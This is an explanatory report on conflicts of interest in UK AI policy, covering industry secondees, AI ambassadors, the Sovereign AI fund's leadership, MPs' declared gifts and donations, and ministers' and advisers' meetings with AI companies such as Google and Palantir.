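TBI said the secondment was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it on LinkedIn at the time. He therefore did not keep it secret. But readers of the action plan could hardly be expected to look up its contributors there, and they would not have learned from his post what he was allowed to see or whether he had to stay out of anything that concerned TBI's donors.

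#### Laura Gilbert

Gilbert was a senior official in Downing Street until January 2025, and had created the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for the public sector. She then joined the Ellison Institute of Technology to run a programme on AI for government. The institute seconded her back to government, at DSIT, while the department was taking over her old team. After four months she left DSIT and became TBI's head of AI.

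The investigation's opening says that TBI hired Laura Gilbert and sent her "straight back" to her old job. Gilbert told openDemocracy (2026) that the secondment came from the Ellison Institute. Her biography in OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* supports this, describing her as an Ellison Institute employee who spent one day a week at TBI and another at DSIT as an expert adviser. The two institutes ran her programme together and Ellison funded both, which makes the confusion understandable. But she did not formally return to her old job, and said she was helping to hand it over to an interim replacement.

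A handover is a sensible reason to bring someone back for a day a week, but Gilbert was advising a government department about AI while working for an organisation that wanted to supply it to governments. Her programme was meant to deliver "AI solutions" to governments, according to *Dr Laura Gilbert*, published by the Ellison Institute of Technology. There is no evidence that she used the secondment to promote the institute's products.

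She still has an official role. The Government Digital Service (GDS) lists her as a member of its Responsible AI Advisory Panel and states her job at TBI. This is more open than an unannounced secondment, because anyone reading the panel's advice can see who employs her.

#### Faculty and Public Digital

Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and advice, lent Kyle an employee for one day a week during the 2024 election campaign. Labour valued the help at £36,000, or more than £4,000 a day. This was probably close to what Faculty would charge a client and far more than the employee earned. In October, after Kyle had become technology secretary, Faculty lent his department a mid-level employee, possibly the same person, for four months.

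Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6m and £4.5m. They came from the education department and the housing and local government department, so there is no direct link to the secondee at DSIT. An indirect link cannot be ruled out, because the government declined to tell openDemocracy what the secondee did there.

Emily Middleton came from Public Digital, a technology consultancy. After the election DSIT hired her as a senior civil servant on a salary of between £125,000 and £208,000. She then had no outside employer to return to, which removed the main problem with a secondment. But her earlier secondment had given her a chance to impress a future minister that other candidates for a senior post would not have had.

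#### The rules for secondees

A government spokesperson said that "the usual propriety and ethics rules" apply to all secondees. These presumably require secondees to declare interests, stay out of decisions that affect their home employer and protect confidential information. The spokesperson did not name the rules or say what any of these five people had to declare.

The Business Appointment Rules are a poor fit for secondments because they deal mainly with people who leave government for a new employer. The greatest risk with a secondee arises while they are working in a department and still have ties to an old employer. Secondments can also weaken the lobbying ban. A former official under a ban cannot approach old colleagues to influence policy for a new employer. But if that employer lends the official back to the department, they can advise those colleagues every week, and nobody would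 call it lobbying because the department invited them in.

*DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Meta is instead giving $1m for a group of "AI fellows" to spend a year building tools for public services. It is funding them through a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. If the fellows don't work for Meta, they have less reason to favour it than its own staff would on secondment, though Meta still gains goodwill in the department. The tools will also be open source, so other people can inspect them.

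### From industry into government

Some people leave their employer to join the government. Kirsty Innes ran TBI's digital government unit, then technology policy at Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer, before becoming a special adviser at DSIT in September 2025. Ministers choose special advisers partly for their political views, so it is not surprising that a government keen on AI picked someone who had worked on it for Blair. Unlike Westgarth, she was on the public payroll, and the rules on jobs after office will apply when she leaves.

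#### The AI ambassadors

In November 2025 ministers appointed three "AI ambassadors" to encourage people to use AI. They were Raia Hadsell, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind; Tom Blomfield, who co-founded the online bank Monzo; and Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The government's announcement, quoted in MIT's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* (2025), said Johnson would be a "standard bearer", helping businesses and public services adopt AI.

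On 13 July 2026, Blomfield announced that he was joining Anthropic's compute team, which secures computing power for its models, and taking leave from the start-up investor Y Combinator (Coulter, 2026, *Anthropic recruits Monzo cofounder Tom Blomfield for AI compute team*). His term as ambassador was due to run until 21 November. Coulter does not mention the ambassadorship, and there seems to be no public statement about whether Blomfield gave it up. Like Clifford, he was a direct ministerial appointee, so he did not need clearance for the new job.

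If he stayed on, he was encouraging public services to use AI while working for a company that sells it to them. Hadsell had a similar conflict from the start because of her job at Google. But the role took only two days a year and gave the ambassadors no power over contracts or regulation, so the practical risk was small, and the main benefit to a company might be the title.

The time commitment and dates come from a minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The MP had also asked about pay, which the minister promised to include, but the answer gave no figures. It also listed Clifford as the prime minister's current AI adviser almost five months after he had left. Outsiders will struggle to keep track of a department's appointments if its own list contains mistakes like these.

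#### Suzanne Ashman at Sovereign AI

Ashman has much more power than the ambassadors. In May 2026 she became managing partner of Sovereign AI, the government's £500m fund for British AI companies. She had spent a decade investing in start-ups at LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to Sovereign AI (2026). She is also Blair's daughter-in-law (EMEA Finance, *The UK government bets big on AI*).

An MP asked whether political connections might influence the choice of the fund's leader. Kanishka Narayan replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), that more than 60 people had applied, that the competition had five stages over three months and that ministers had no say in the result. This is the government's account of its own process, but nothing has emerged to contradict it. The family connection alone is not evidence of favouritism, and on the government's account Ashman faced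 far more competition than Clifford or the ambassadors, whom ministers appointed directly.

Her old investments matter more, because she chairs the committee that makes individual funding decisions up to a set limit. Some applicants may be companies that LocalGlobe or Latitude already partly owns. Partners in venture capital firms often keep a share of the profits from investments they made before they left. If Ashman has kept such a share, she could profit when the fund supports one of these companies.

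Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) says that Ashman withdraws from decisions that could involve a real or perceived conflict, and that she agreed the details with the permanent secretary. Despite its title, the page declares no particular interests. It lists no shareholdings or companies and does not mention Blair.

Clifford's declaration as Starmer's adviser listed about 40 direct investments and the conditions he accepted. A similar list for Ashman would let a journalist compare each new investment with her interests and ask whether she had withdrawn. Without one, the public has to trust that she and the permanent secretary correctly judged when she should withdraw. Some details may be commercially confidential, but the company names probably aren't, since venture capital firms usually advertise their investments.

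The fund's chair, James Wise, also has a conflict of interest, because he is still a partner at Balderton Capital, another venture capital firm. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) quotes him boasting at the launch that the fund had met a company's founders on a Monday, checked the business on Tuesday and decided on Wednesday. Young companies short of money will welcome that speed, but it leaves about a day to find out whether anyone making the decision has a stake in the company or one of its rivals. The fund can do that only if it already has a complete list of the decision-makers' interests.

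### When government needs people from the industry

The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from industry and universities. The case for doing so is strongest for technical work that few people can do. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2023 to become chief technology officer of what is now the AI Security Institute, and later also became Starmer's AI adviser (Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). An institute that tests the most advanced models needs some staff who know how companies build them, and most people with that knowledge have worked for one of a few companies. If the institute refused to hire them, it would depend more on what the companies chose to tell it.

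The same argument works less well for the secondments from the two institutes. Westgarth was a policy adviser, and the civil service already has many of them. Gilbert had rare technical experience, but she had worked for the government until January 2025, so her secondment brought back expertise the department had just lost.

Pay is an obstacle to hiring such people permanently. The top earners on TBI's new AI team reportedly make up to £370,000, well above the top of Middleton's salary range at DSIT, and the government's Incubator for AI has reportedly struggled to attract staff. A secondee whose employer covers the salary solves that problem for a few months. But it also lets the organisations with the most money to spare choose who gets to help, and a ten-person start-up is unlikely to be able to give a department one of its staff for 11 months. Tim Flagg, who runs UKAI, a trade body representing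 British AI companies, said "our voice is not being heard" in *Labour's open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul*, an article archived by News Sniffer.

Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objected to asking staff from TBI and the Ellison Institute for any help in writing technology policy. That goes too far if it would also exclude people like Leung, who had left OpenAI before she joined the government. Westgarth was still on TBI's payroll. A department that wants someone from TBI or Faculty could ask them to leave their employer first, then hire them on a fixed-term contract and pay their salary itself.

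## Donations, hospitality and shareholdings of serving politicians

Parliament requires its members to disclose a great deal, but it forbids less than many people probably assume. An MP who accepted a £350 dinner in London from Larry Ellison would have to register it within 28 days. Ellison can, however, give Tony Blair's institute hundreds of millions of pounds without any serving politician having to declare it.

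### What politicians and parties have to declare

The House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules* (2023) lists ten kinds of interest that MPs must register, from earnings to relatives who work as lobbyists. The register is meant to cover anything that others might reasonably think influences an MP's actions, speeches or votes. Peers have their own register. Ministers follow the rules of whichever House they sit in and also make a confidential declaration to the government. Parties report to the Electoral Commission, which regulates political finance.

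| Who | What they declare | Above what value | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | Gifts and hospitality | £300 a year from one source | Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards | 28 days |
| MP | Donations for political work | £1,500 | Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards | 28 days |
| MP | Shares | £70,000, or 15% of the company | Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards | 28 days |
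| Peer | Gifts and other benefits | £300 | Registrar of Lords' Interests | One month |
| Peer | Shares | £100,000, or a controlling interest | Registrar of Lords' Interests | One month |
| Minister | Any interest that might conflict with the job | No minimum | Permanent secretary and Independent Adviser | 14 days after appointment |
| Party | Donations to head office | £11,180 | Electoral Commission | 30 days after the quarter ends |
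| Party | Donations to a local branch | £2,230 | Electoral Commission | 30 days after the quarter ends |

MPs have to add up gifts from the same source, so two £200 dinners from one company in a calendar year would have to be registered. They add up donations only if each is over £500. A company could therefore give an MP's office £500 several times a year without the donations appearing in the register.

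The Lords has relaxed its rules. Its threshold for shares was £50,000 until a committee proposed doubling it, according to Hansard's *Thursday 14th September 2023* (2023). In April 2025 peers also stopped having to register unpaid roles. Baroness Manningham-Buller, who chaired the committee behind the change, argued in Hansard's *Wednesday 5th March 2025* (2025) that the paperwork was out of proportion to the small gain in transparency. She was thinking of charities, but the change would probably also benefit a peer who advised an AI company unpaid. The Lords has tightened one rule, so peers who speak in a debate must now say what their financial interest is instead of just referring to the register, as the government's chief whip reminded them in Hansard's *Tuesday 24th June 2025* (2025).

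Party donations take the longest to become public. A party has 30 days to check that a donor is permissible, according to the Electoral Commission's *£1.9m received by political parties in final days of campaign*. Outside election campaigns, parties report donations only once a quarter, and the commission then needs time to publish the figures. Donations that Reform UK accepted on 4 July 2026 were officially published on 3 December.

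Donors can also legally keep their names out of the records by giving to a party through a club or other unincorporated association. These associations have to register with the Electoral Commission only once they give more than £37,270 in a year, and they then have to report the gifts they receive above £11,180. The Electoral Reform Society's *ERS Briefing on Political Finance* (2026) calls them a potential conduit for foreign money. No AI company is known to have used one.

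### What the rules forbid

MPs may not take bribes, and they may not sell advice on how Parliament works or how to influence it. If a company has paid them, they may not start or join proceedings or meetings that would benefit it financially. They can take part in a debate that merely affects its industry if they declare the interest. So an MP paid by an AI company could speak against regulating AI, but could not ask a minister to give the company a contract.

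MPs also have to refuse support worth more than £500 from anyone who isn't a permissible donor. The main permissible donors are people on a UK electoral register and companies that are registered and do business in the UK. An American technology company can satisfy this rule by paying through its British subsidiary.

Almost everything else, including outside jobs like Tom Tugendhat's at Brox.ai, is allowed as long as the MP discloses it. The guide says that registering an interest does not imply wrongdoing. An MP who registers an interest late can usually correct the error through a procedure called rectification, after which a note appears beside the entry.

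### A night at Ditchley Park

On 3 April 2025 Kenneth Stevenson, a Labour backbencher, accepted travel, a night's stay and hospitality at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire that hosts political conferences. He was attending the AI Parliamentary Scheme, which the think tank Demos ran and Google funded. Parallel Parliament's *Kenneth Stevenson Financial Disclosures* lists the benefit at £531.82.

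The benefit was worth more than £300, so Stevenson had to register it by 1 May. It was also worth more than £500, so he had to make sure that Google UK Ltd, the subsidiary named as the donor, was permissible. The entry appeared on 23 April, 20 days after his stay. The commissioner's office updates the register every two weeks while Parliament is sitting, and the Electoral Commission uses it for its own records. Entries stay for 12 months, so this one would have dropped out of the current register in spring 2026. If Stevenson spoke about AI regulation after that, he might still have to mention the visit, because the duty to declare relevant interests in debates covers past ones.

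Five Conservatives went too. *Artificial intelligence, artificial support*, a column by Hughes for the left-wing Morning Star, names them as Helen Whately, David Davis, John Whittingdale, Peter Fortune and Damian Hinds, and puts the cost at £400 to £600 per MP. Demos said it had invited all 650 MPs. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP who sponsored the scheme but missed this event, claimed that 30 were joining.

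The scheme was supposed to help MPs develop "effective scrutiny" of AI. Hughes doubted that a scheme funded by Google would ask whether AI needs heavier regulation. His worry is reasonable, but he doesn't report what the MPs heard or who spoke to them. Most of the MPs were also in opposition, with little direct say over government policy. The money was trivial for the MPs, and the more important question is whether a company should pay for lessons in how to scrutinise its own industry. The register is of little use in answering that, because it shows what each MP received but not the programme or what Google paid Demos.

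### Glastonbury and other gifts from technology companies

UK Parliament's *Register of Members' Financial Interests* (2026) shows that Dan Aldridge, a Labour MP, received £2,908.02 of hospitality at Glastonbury in June 2025 as a guest of YouTube, which Google owns. Jake Richards, another Labour MP, registered the same sum from Google that July, so he was probably there as well. In the same month, Fred Thomas of Labour registered £2,090.84 from Google and Nusrat Ghani, a Conservative, registered £1,057.78.

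Gagan Mohindra, also a Conservative, registered £160 from Google in June 2026. That is below the threshold, so he was either being cautious or had received something else from the company that year.

Together with Ditchley Park, these entries total about £12,000 for 11 MPs. This is a minimum, because neither Parliament nor the Electoral Commission sorts donors by industry, and there may be entries under other names or from other years. MPs also classify similar gifts differently. Aldridge listed his hospitality under donations and other support, while Richards listed the same sum under gifts. Most of the money probably had little to do with AI, since it came from a company that also sells advertising and runs a video site.

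Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, registered support from a smaller AI company, Neural Voice AI, in August 2025, according to Beyond the Vote's *Register of interests* (2026). That page doesn't give the value of the support, but Sewards listed it in a category for support worth more than £1,500.

### Donations to parties

Microsoft gave Labour £30,000 on 30 April 2024, about two months before the election that brought the party to power. Consolidate's page *MICROSOFT LIMITED*, which draws on official records, lists no other party donation by the company. It does list 159 government contracts worth £952m, some of which are for routine support of software that public bodies already use. Nothing connects any of the contracts to the donation. Faculty's loan of an employee to Peter Kyle was worth slightly more than Microsoft's donation.

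A third case turned out to be a mistake. On 3 December 2026 the Electoral Commission published records of three donations from Palantir to Nigel Farage's Reform UK, totalling £18,000. Each was under the £11,180 threshold, but parties have to report smaller donations once the total from one donor exceeds it. Farage at first defended the donations, saying he thought Palantir "did some work for us" and calling it a donation in kind, according to LBC's *Tech firm Palantir donates £18k to Reform UK, electoral watchdog reports reveal*, although the records described them as cash.

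Reform said it had wrongly named Palantir as the donor that sponsored a fringe event at its conference. Lynch reports in *Reform to correct donations records after £18,000 misattributed to Palantir* that Palantir said it had given the party nothing. The company had been due to sponsor an event, but the plan fell through. Barber (2026) reports in *Electoral Commission says it is in contact with Reform* that the party asked to name a different donor and that the commission was trying to find out how the error happened.

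Farage's explanation doesn't fit the correction, though he may have been guessing about an entry he hadn't seen. Because both the supposed donor and the recipient deny the donation, it shouldn't count towards any total of AI money. The commission published the entries despite its checks on donations, which shows how far it relies on parties to fill in their own returns correctly.

### How AI money compares with other money

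Recorded gifts and donations from AI companies are tiny compared with other money in British politics. Parties accepted £64.8m in 2025, including public funds, according to the Electoral Commission's *Political parties accept almost £65m in donations in 2025*. In July to September 2026 alone, they accepted £87.1m (Electoral Commission, *Political parties accept over £87m in donations in third quarter of 2026*). Two cryptocurrency billionaires, Christopher Harborne and Ben Delo, gave £72m of that to Reform. Even in sponsorship, Reform's returns for that quarter included £72,000 from Heathrow and £30,000 from British American Tobacco, according to *Donations cap time?* (Geoghegan, 2026).

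The same is true of hospitality. MPs declared more than £1m of gifts in the year after the 2024 election, according to de Wolfe's *MPs declare more than £1m of gifts and hospitality*. Labour MPs alone accepted £142,621 of hospitality from Middle Eastern governments and organisations in 2025, according to LabourList's *Labour MPs receive more in hospitality from Middle East than unions* (2026). That is more than ten times the sum traced to Google.

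Much larger sums from the industry have gone elsewhere. Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to pay Rishi Sunak about £1.1m in shares and cash for a year's work, all of it for charity. Ellison's gifts and pledges to Blair's institute are about four times the total that British parties accepted in 2025, though he spread them over several years. The law on donors may be part of the reason, because an American who is not on a UK electoral register cannot personally give an MP more than £500 but can fund a British institute without limit.

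The National's opening claim about donations and hospitality is true, at least for Google and Microsoft, but these are the smallest of the industry's financial ties to politicians. Company donations are also an incomplete measure, because shareholders in AI companies can donate in their own names.

### Jason Stockwood's shares and donations

Lord Stockwood, investment minister under Keir Starmer, was both a shareholder and a donor. Democracy for Sale reported in March 2026 that he held shares in Perplexity, in at least 11 other technology companies, including Tesla, and in three investment funds. It assumed each holding was worth at least £100,000, the Lords registration threshold, which would make his technology shares worth at least £1.2m, and possibly much more. Perplexity's valuation had risen 40-fold since January 2024, to $20bn.

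Stockwood had also given Labour £59,000 since 2019, of which £20,000 paid for his own unsuccessful campaign to become mayor of Greater Lincolnshire in 2025. Starmer gave him a peerage and the ministerial job that September. Susan Hawley of Spotlight on Corruption said this risked creating the perception that donations can help someone get a public appointment. The perception is understandable, but nobody has produced evidence that the donations got him the job. The other £39,000, given over about six years, is modest by the standards of party donors, and Stockwood was a plausible investment minister anyway because he had made his fortune in e-commerce.

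The shares raised a more practical problem, because an investment minister may deal with companies he partly owns, or with their rivals. A new minister's permanent secretary reviews the declaration first, and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus, then checks it and can give further advice. The minister remains personally responsible for avoiding a conflict. There are three main ways to deal with shares:

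- **Disposal.** The minister sells them. This removes the conflict, but it may be difficult with a company like Perplexity, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange.
- **A blind arrangement.** Someone else manages the shares without consulting or informing the minister. Magnus regards this and disposal as the most effective options, especially for ministers whose work has wide economic or commercial effects. But a minister knows what went into the arrangement, and if the shares are hard to sell, can guess that they are still there.
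- **Recusal.** The minister keeps the shares and stays out of decisions that might affect them, sometimes with a second minister taking over. Magnus has to agree to this.

Ministers can break a recusal without meaning to. Starmer had agreed to stay out of matters concerning a bill on football regulation, but officials later asked him to confirm that he was content with the proposed chair of the new regulator. In November 2025 he wrote to Magnus expressing regret for his involvement. An investment minister with stakes in a dozen technology companies would have far more chances to make the same mistake.

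When the government defended Stockwood, it did not say which arrangement applied to his shares. The public could see what he owned in the Lords register, but couldn't tell whether he controlled the shares or which decisions, if any, he avoided. Magnus publishes a list of ministers' relevant interests, but leaves out most shareholdings that are already in Parliament's registers. The list is supposed to appear every quarter, yet only three editions came out in the year to March 2026. Magnus says reshuffles can cause delays.

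No report shows that Stockwood made or influenced a decision that helped Perplexity, including on the copyright change that worried campaigners.

### A fictitious investor and a promise of £5,000

In 2025, a reporter working for Democracy for Sale and the campaign group Led By Donkeys posed as a consultant to a firm managing the money of a wealthy Chinese family that supposedly wanted to invest in British AI. The reporter approached Chamber UK, a company owned by Ben Howlett, a former Conservative MP. Chamber UK introduced the reporter to more than a dozen Labour MPs for a promised £5,000, according to Democracy for Sale's *We paid an ex-Tory MP to lobby for our fake Chinese firm*. The investigators also paid for two pro-China posts on PoliticsUK, an influential social media account that Howlett owns.

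The test shows that meeting MPs through an intermediary can be cheap, and that Howlett's company failed to discover that its client didn't exist. It provides much less evidence about the MPs' conduct. There is no suggestion that any of them took money or did anything for the investor, and MPs have good reasons to meet people who might bring jobs to their constituencies. The £5,000 was for Chamber UK, so the MPs had no payment to register.

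The Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists investigated Chamber UK after a complaint and closed the case in early 2026, finding no breach of lobbying law. Democracy for Sale doesn't give the regulator's reasons, but accepts that the finding may well be correct. The most likely reason is that consultant lobbyists must register only if they contact ministers or permanent secretaries for a client, so introducing clients to backbench MPs doesn't require registration.

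Democracy for Sale also complained that the regulator had never contacted it. The regulator may not have needed to if the case depended only on who the MPs were. But the reporter could have told the regulator whether Howlett had also offered to approach ministers, which might have made the law apply to Chamber UK.

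## Ministers' meetings with AI companies and what goes unrecorded

A large AI company rarely needs an intermediary like Chamber UK to reach a minister. It can ask for a meeting itself, and if the minister agrees, the meeting should eventually appear in a published list. These lists are the main public evidence of who talks to the government about AI, but they leave out phone calls, text messages and everything companies say to special advisers.

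### How a meeting reaches the public record

Civil servants record ministers' meetings with outside organisations, and each department publishes its list every three months in a transparency release. Each entry gives the minister's name, the date, the organisation and a few words about the purpose. Departments publish similar lists for permanent secretaries and directors general, but not normally for officials below them. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by europeanpowell, reports that one such official, Imran Shafi, DSIT's director of AI opportunities, joined the data centre company Nscale in June 2025.

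The register of consultant lobbyists fills only a few of the gaps.

| Contact | Where it is published |
|---|---|
| A minister meets a company | Department's quarterly release |
| A permanent secretary or director general meets a company | Department's quarterly release |
| A special adviser meets a technology company | Nowhere |
| A company messages, emails or casually phones a minister | Nowhere, unless a registered consultant does it |
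| A minister meets a party donor as a donor | Nowhere |
| A consultant lobbies a minister for a client | Lobbying register, if the consultant is registered for VAT |

The big AI companies mostly use in-house lobbyists, who don't have to register. The Ethics and Integrity Commission heard that the register captures only 4-6% of lobbying, according to Wingate's *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says*. Transparency International UK's evidence to the commission, *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026), put the figure at 4% at most. The campaign group based this on records from 2020 and called the result inconclusive, because matching names between the register and the departments' lists is so laborious. The commission has proposed a register of all lobbying.

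If an in-house lobbyist from OpenAI meets a minister, the meeting should still appear in the department's published list, but these lists usually name the organisation and not the people it sent. In April 2025 someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the papers behind meetings that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had held with several organisations, including one with Meta on 9 July 2024. Almost two months later, DSIT (2025) released some of them, including a briefing for a meeting with Nick Clegg, who worked for Meta until January 2025. Someone who saw only the company's name would not know that a former deputy prime minister had attended. George Osborne could meet ministers for OpenAI without being named, so the lists are a poor test of whether the company hired him for access.

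### Vague entries and slow publication

Descriptions of meetings are very short, averaging 11 words in the second half of 2025, down from 13 in 2024, according to Transparency International UK. Entries in Scotland's lobbying register, which lobbyists write themselves, averaged 118 words. Common UK government descriptions included "introductory meeting" and "to discuss the industrial strategy". In late 2024 DSIT officials recorded one meeting with Google as a "chat on AI opportunities and technology in government", according to UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025). Officials met Google at least eight times over three months in late 2024, more often than they met any other company.

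The official record of a minister's meeting can be accurate but omit who arranged it. In March 2025 Douglas Alexander, then a trade minister, met almost two dozen firms to discuss "the current trading environment". The official list included Flint Global, a lobbying firm, as just one of those firms. Bychawski and Geoghegan obtained emails under freedom of information law showing that Flint had chosen the guests and the topic and hosted the event at its London office (*Burnham's chief of staff hosted minister for confidential clients*). The EU's lobbying register listed at least six of the guests, including Amazon, as Flint clients. Flint declared no lobbying in Britain for that period, which may have been legal because the law treats arranging an event differently from lobbying for a client.

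Departments have become more punctual in publishing records of ministers' meetings, and met the government's deadlines in all four quarters of 2025, but the deadlines are generous. When Transparency International UK published its count of AI lobbying on 12 November 2026, its data on British ministers ended in late June, before Andy Burnham became prime minister.

Freedom of information requests can fill some of the gaps, but they are slow and departments can refuse them. In April 2026 the health department was withholding briefings on Palantir that officials had written for ministers, on the grounds that it had used them to develop policy. Good Law Project's *Streeting refuses to publish secret Palantir NHS briefings* (2026) announced legal action over the refusal.

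### Varun Chandra's 16 meetings

Varun Chandra, Keir Starmer's chief business adviser, met senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta 16 times between October 2024 and October 2025. None of these meetings appeared in a transparency release, because special advisers have to declare only their meetings with the media. The Guardian needed 12 months of freedom of information requests to confirm them.

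The records give more detail than a typical ministerial entry. Eastern Eye reports that Chandra offered to help Siobhan Wilson, who runs Oracle in the UK, meet the prime minister, and did preparatory work for a meeting between Starmer and Amazon's chief executive. At least four of the meetings covered changes to regulation. Executives from Meta, Microsoft and Oracle apparently raised AI, data centres or AI Growth Zones. Chandra also discussed Donald Trump's priorities with Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair, and briefed him on Trump's state visit to Britain.

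Chandra broke no disclosure rule, and much of this looks like a business adviser's normal work. Downing Street pointed to a trade deal with the United States and American investment he had helped to secure. But if Starmer had held the same 16 conversations, his office would have had to disclose them. An adviser who can get a company a meeting with the prime minister may be more useful to it than many junior ministers, whose meetings are disclosed.

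Sixteen is also a minimum, because the Cabinet Office had rejected the Guardian's request for all of Chandra's outside meetings as "vexatious". Civil servants already record special advisers' meetings, so publishing them would probably take little extra work. The Cabinet Office (2026) does publish special advisers' relevant interests, which show what an adviser might gain from a decision but not which companies have asked for it.

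### Palantir's WhatsApp messages

Foxglove, the campaign group that opposed Tom Watson's move to Palantir, used a freedom of information request to obtain WhatsApp messages between Palantir and a health minister from July 2025 to March 2026. UA.News' *Palantir lobbied to extend AI to UK GP records*, which summarises a Guardian report, says the messages were probably between Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK, and Zubir Ahmed, then a junior minister. Transparency International UK names Ahmed without qualification.

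In February 2026 Palantir suggested using its Foundry software on the records held by general practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors. It said this could help patients see a GP faster and help doctors monitor vulnerable people, while local NHS bodies would keep control of their data. It acknowledged that the subject was politically difficult and advised the government to explain any plan early, because doctors and Palantir's critics would probably object. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, opposes the idea.

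Palantir's £330m NHS contract excluded GP records, so the company was proposing a significant expansion of its work while the government was deciding whether to keep Palantir. The contract's first term ends in March 2027, and the NHS can extend it to 2031, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. If Mosley had made the same case in a minister's office, the department would have had to list the meeting, although perhaps only as a discussion of "NHS data".

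Earlier written lobbying by Palantir had also become public only through a freedom of information request. The company wrote to Tom Pursglove, a welfare minister in Rishi Sunak's government, to promote its software for detecting benefit fraud and ask for a meeting, according to Computing's *Palantir directly lobbied government minister to use its software*.

There is no sign that the messages worked. Palantir said the decision was for the government, and nobody has reported that Ahmed acted on the suggestion. In April he defended Palantir's existing NHS technology as a "success". But he left the government in May and later called for a "forensic" review of the contract (LBC, *Former Labour health minister calls for 'forensic' review of £330m NHS contract*), which suggests that Palantir had not won him over.

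### Have AI meetings really risen eleven-fold?

Transparency International UK counted 42 AI-related contacts in London and Edinburgh in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. If the trend continues, it expects the 2026 count to be about 15 times the 2022 figure, or roughly 630.

Any such count depends on how someone decides which meetings were about AI, and an 11-word description gives little information. Searching the descriptions for "AI" would miss an "introductory meeting" with OpenAI, while counting every meeting with Google would include conversations about advertising or tax. Some of the growth is also probably due to changes in wording. Officials who recorded a meeting about "data analytics" in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, might have called the same conversation "AI" three years later.

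The low starting point makes the multiple sound more dramatic than it is. Forty-two contacts a year is less than one a week across two governments and the Scottish Parliament, and contacts on almost any subject that suddenly became important would grow many times over from there. The increase of about 450 contacts a year is easier to interpret. It takes AI from a minor subject to close to the level of contact that newspapers had. Inforrm's *Murdochs puppet show pulling on the strings of government* (2024) reports that the campaign group Hacked Off counted 534 meetings between the government and the press in the year to September 2023.

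Combining the London and Edinburgh records doesn't affect the trend much. The Scottish records contain 103 AI-related meetings since 2022. Even if all of them had taken place in 2025, contacts with ministers in London would still have risen about ninefold. However, the two sets of records cover different meetings. Scotland's include meetings with backbench members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs), though lobbyists there can avoid declaring a video call by switching off the camera. MPs at Westminster don't have to publish their meetings at all.

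The longer Scottish descriptions probably explain why Transparency International UK could also analyse what lobbyists wanted there. In about 65 of the 103 meetings (63%), they argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it, such as data centres. In nine (9%), they discussed the risks, and the rest were neutral. The gap is wide enough that a few doubtful classifications wouldn't change the overall result. But Scotland has proposals for as many as 23 very large data centres, which may have raised the 63% figure, so the same split might not apply in London.

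### Who met ministers about data centres

*Zoned Out*, Spotlight on Corruption's October 2026 report, covers meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. It found that 79% of the organisations at those meetings were businesses. Spotlight on Corruption sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies. The UA.News headline *UK government held 137 business meetings on data centres* is wrong, because 137 was the number of different businesses that ministers met, not the number of meetings. Those businesses appeared 242 times in total, according to europeanpowell, who advised on the report.

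Those 242 appearances would be 79.3% of about 305, so the percentage seems to count a company once for each meeting it attended. Adding trade associations raises the figure to 84%, which Barber (2026) reported in *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone comparing them with another study needs to know which groups that study counted as business. Spotlight on Corruption put think tanks in a separate category in an earlier study, described in its *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025). Under that approach, a meeting with the Tony Blair Institute would presumably not count as a business meeting, even though the institute gets money from Larry Ellison and Microsoft.

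Companies build and run the data centres, so a high share of meetings with businesses is to be expected. The timing of the other meetings is more worrying. Ministers met two community groups, both after the government had decided to create AI Growth Zones in their areas. The Lanarkshire group met the technology secretary on the day she announced the zone. In the three months before the government published its plans for the zones in November 2025, all 30 outside organisations that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses.

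No environmental group met a minister, permanent secretary or director general about the policy. Some may have dealt with more junior officials, whose meetings the government does not publish. A spokesperson said the government wanted to work with environmental groups and communities as well as industry.

### The figure of 200 meetings

The unsourced figure of more than 200 meetings in Bicer's summary looks low beside the better-documented counts.

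| Count | Who met whom | Period | Total | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicer | Labour ministers and "Silicon Valley firms" | Under two years | Over 200 | About 10 |
| Democracy for Sale | Ministers and five large American companies | July to December 2024 | 90 | 15 |
| Democracy for Sale | As above, plus senior officials and two lobby groups | July to December 2024 | 161 | 27 |
| Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, from The Guardian | Ministers, technology companies and their lobby groups | Two years to October 2025 | At least 639 | 27 |
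| Transparency International UK | British and Scottish ministers and MSPs, on AI | 2025 | Almost 500 | About 40 |

The closest count to the 200 is 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. At that rate, ministers would have passed 200 meetings with these companies in about 13 months. A count limited to Silicon Valley companies would grow more slowly, because it would exclude Amazon and Microsoft, which are based near Seattle. That might explain the lower figure, but the origin of the 200 remains unknown. It also can't be described as a count of AI meetings, because the companies could have been discussing anything.

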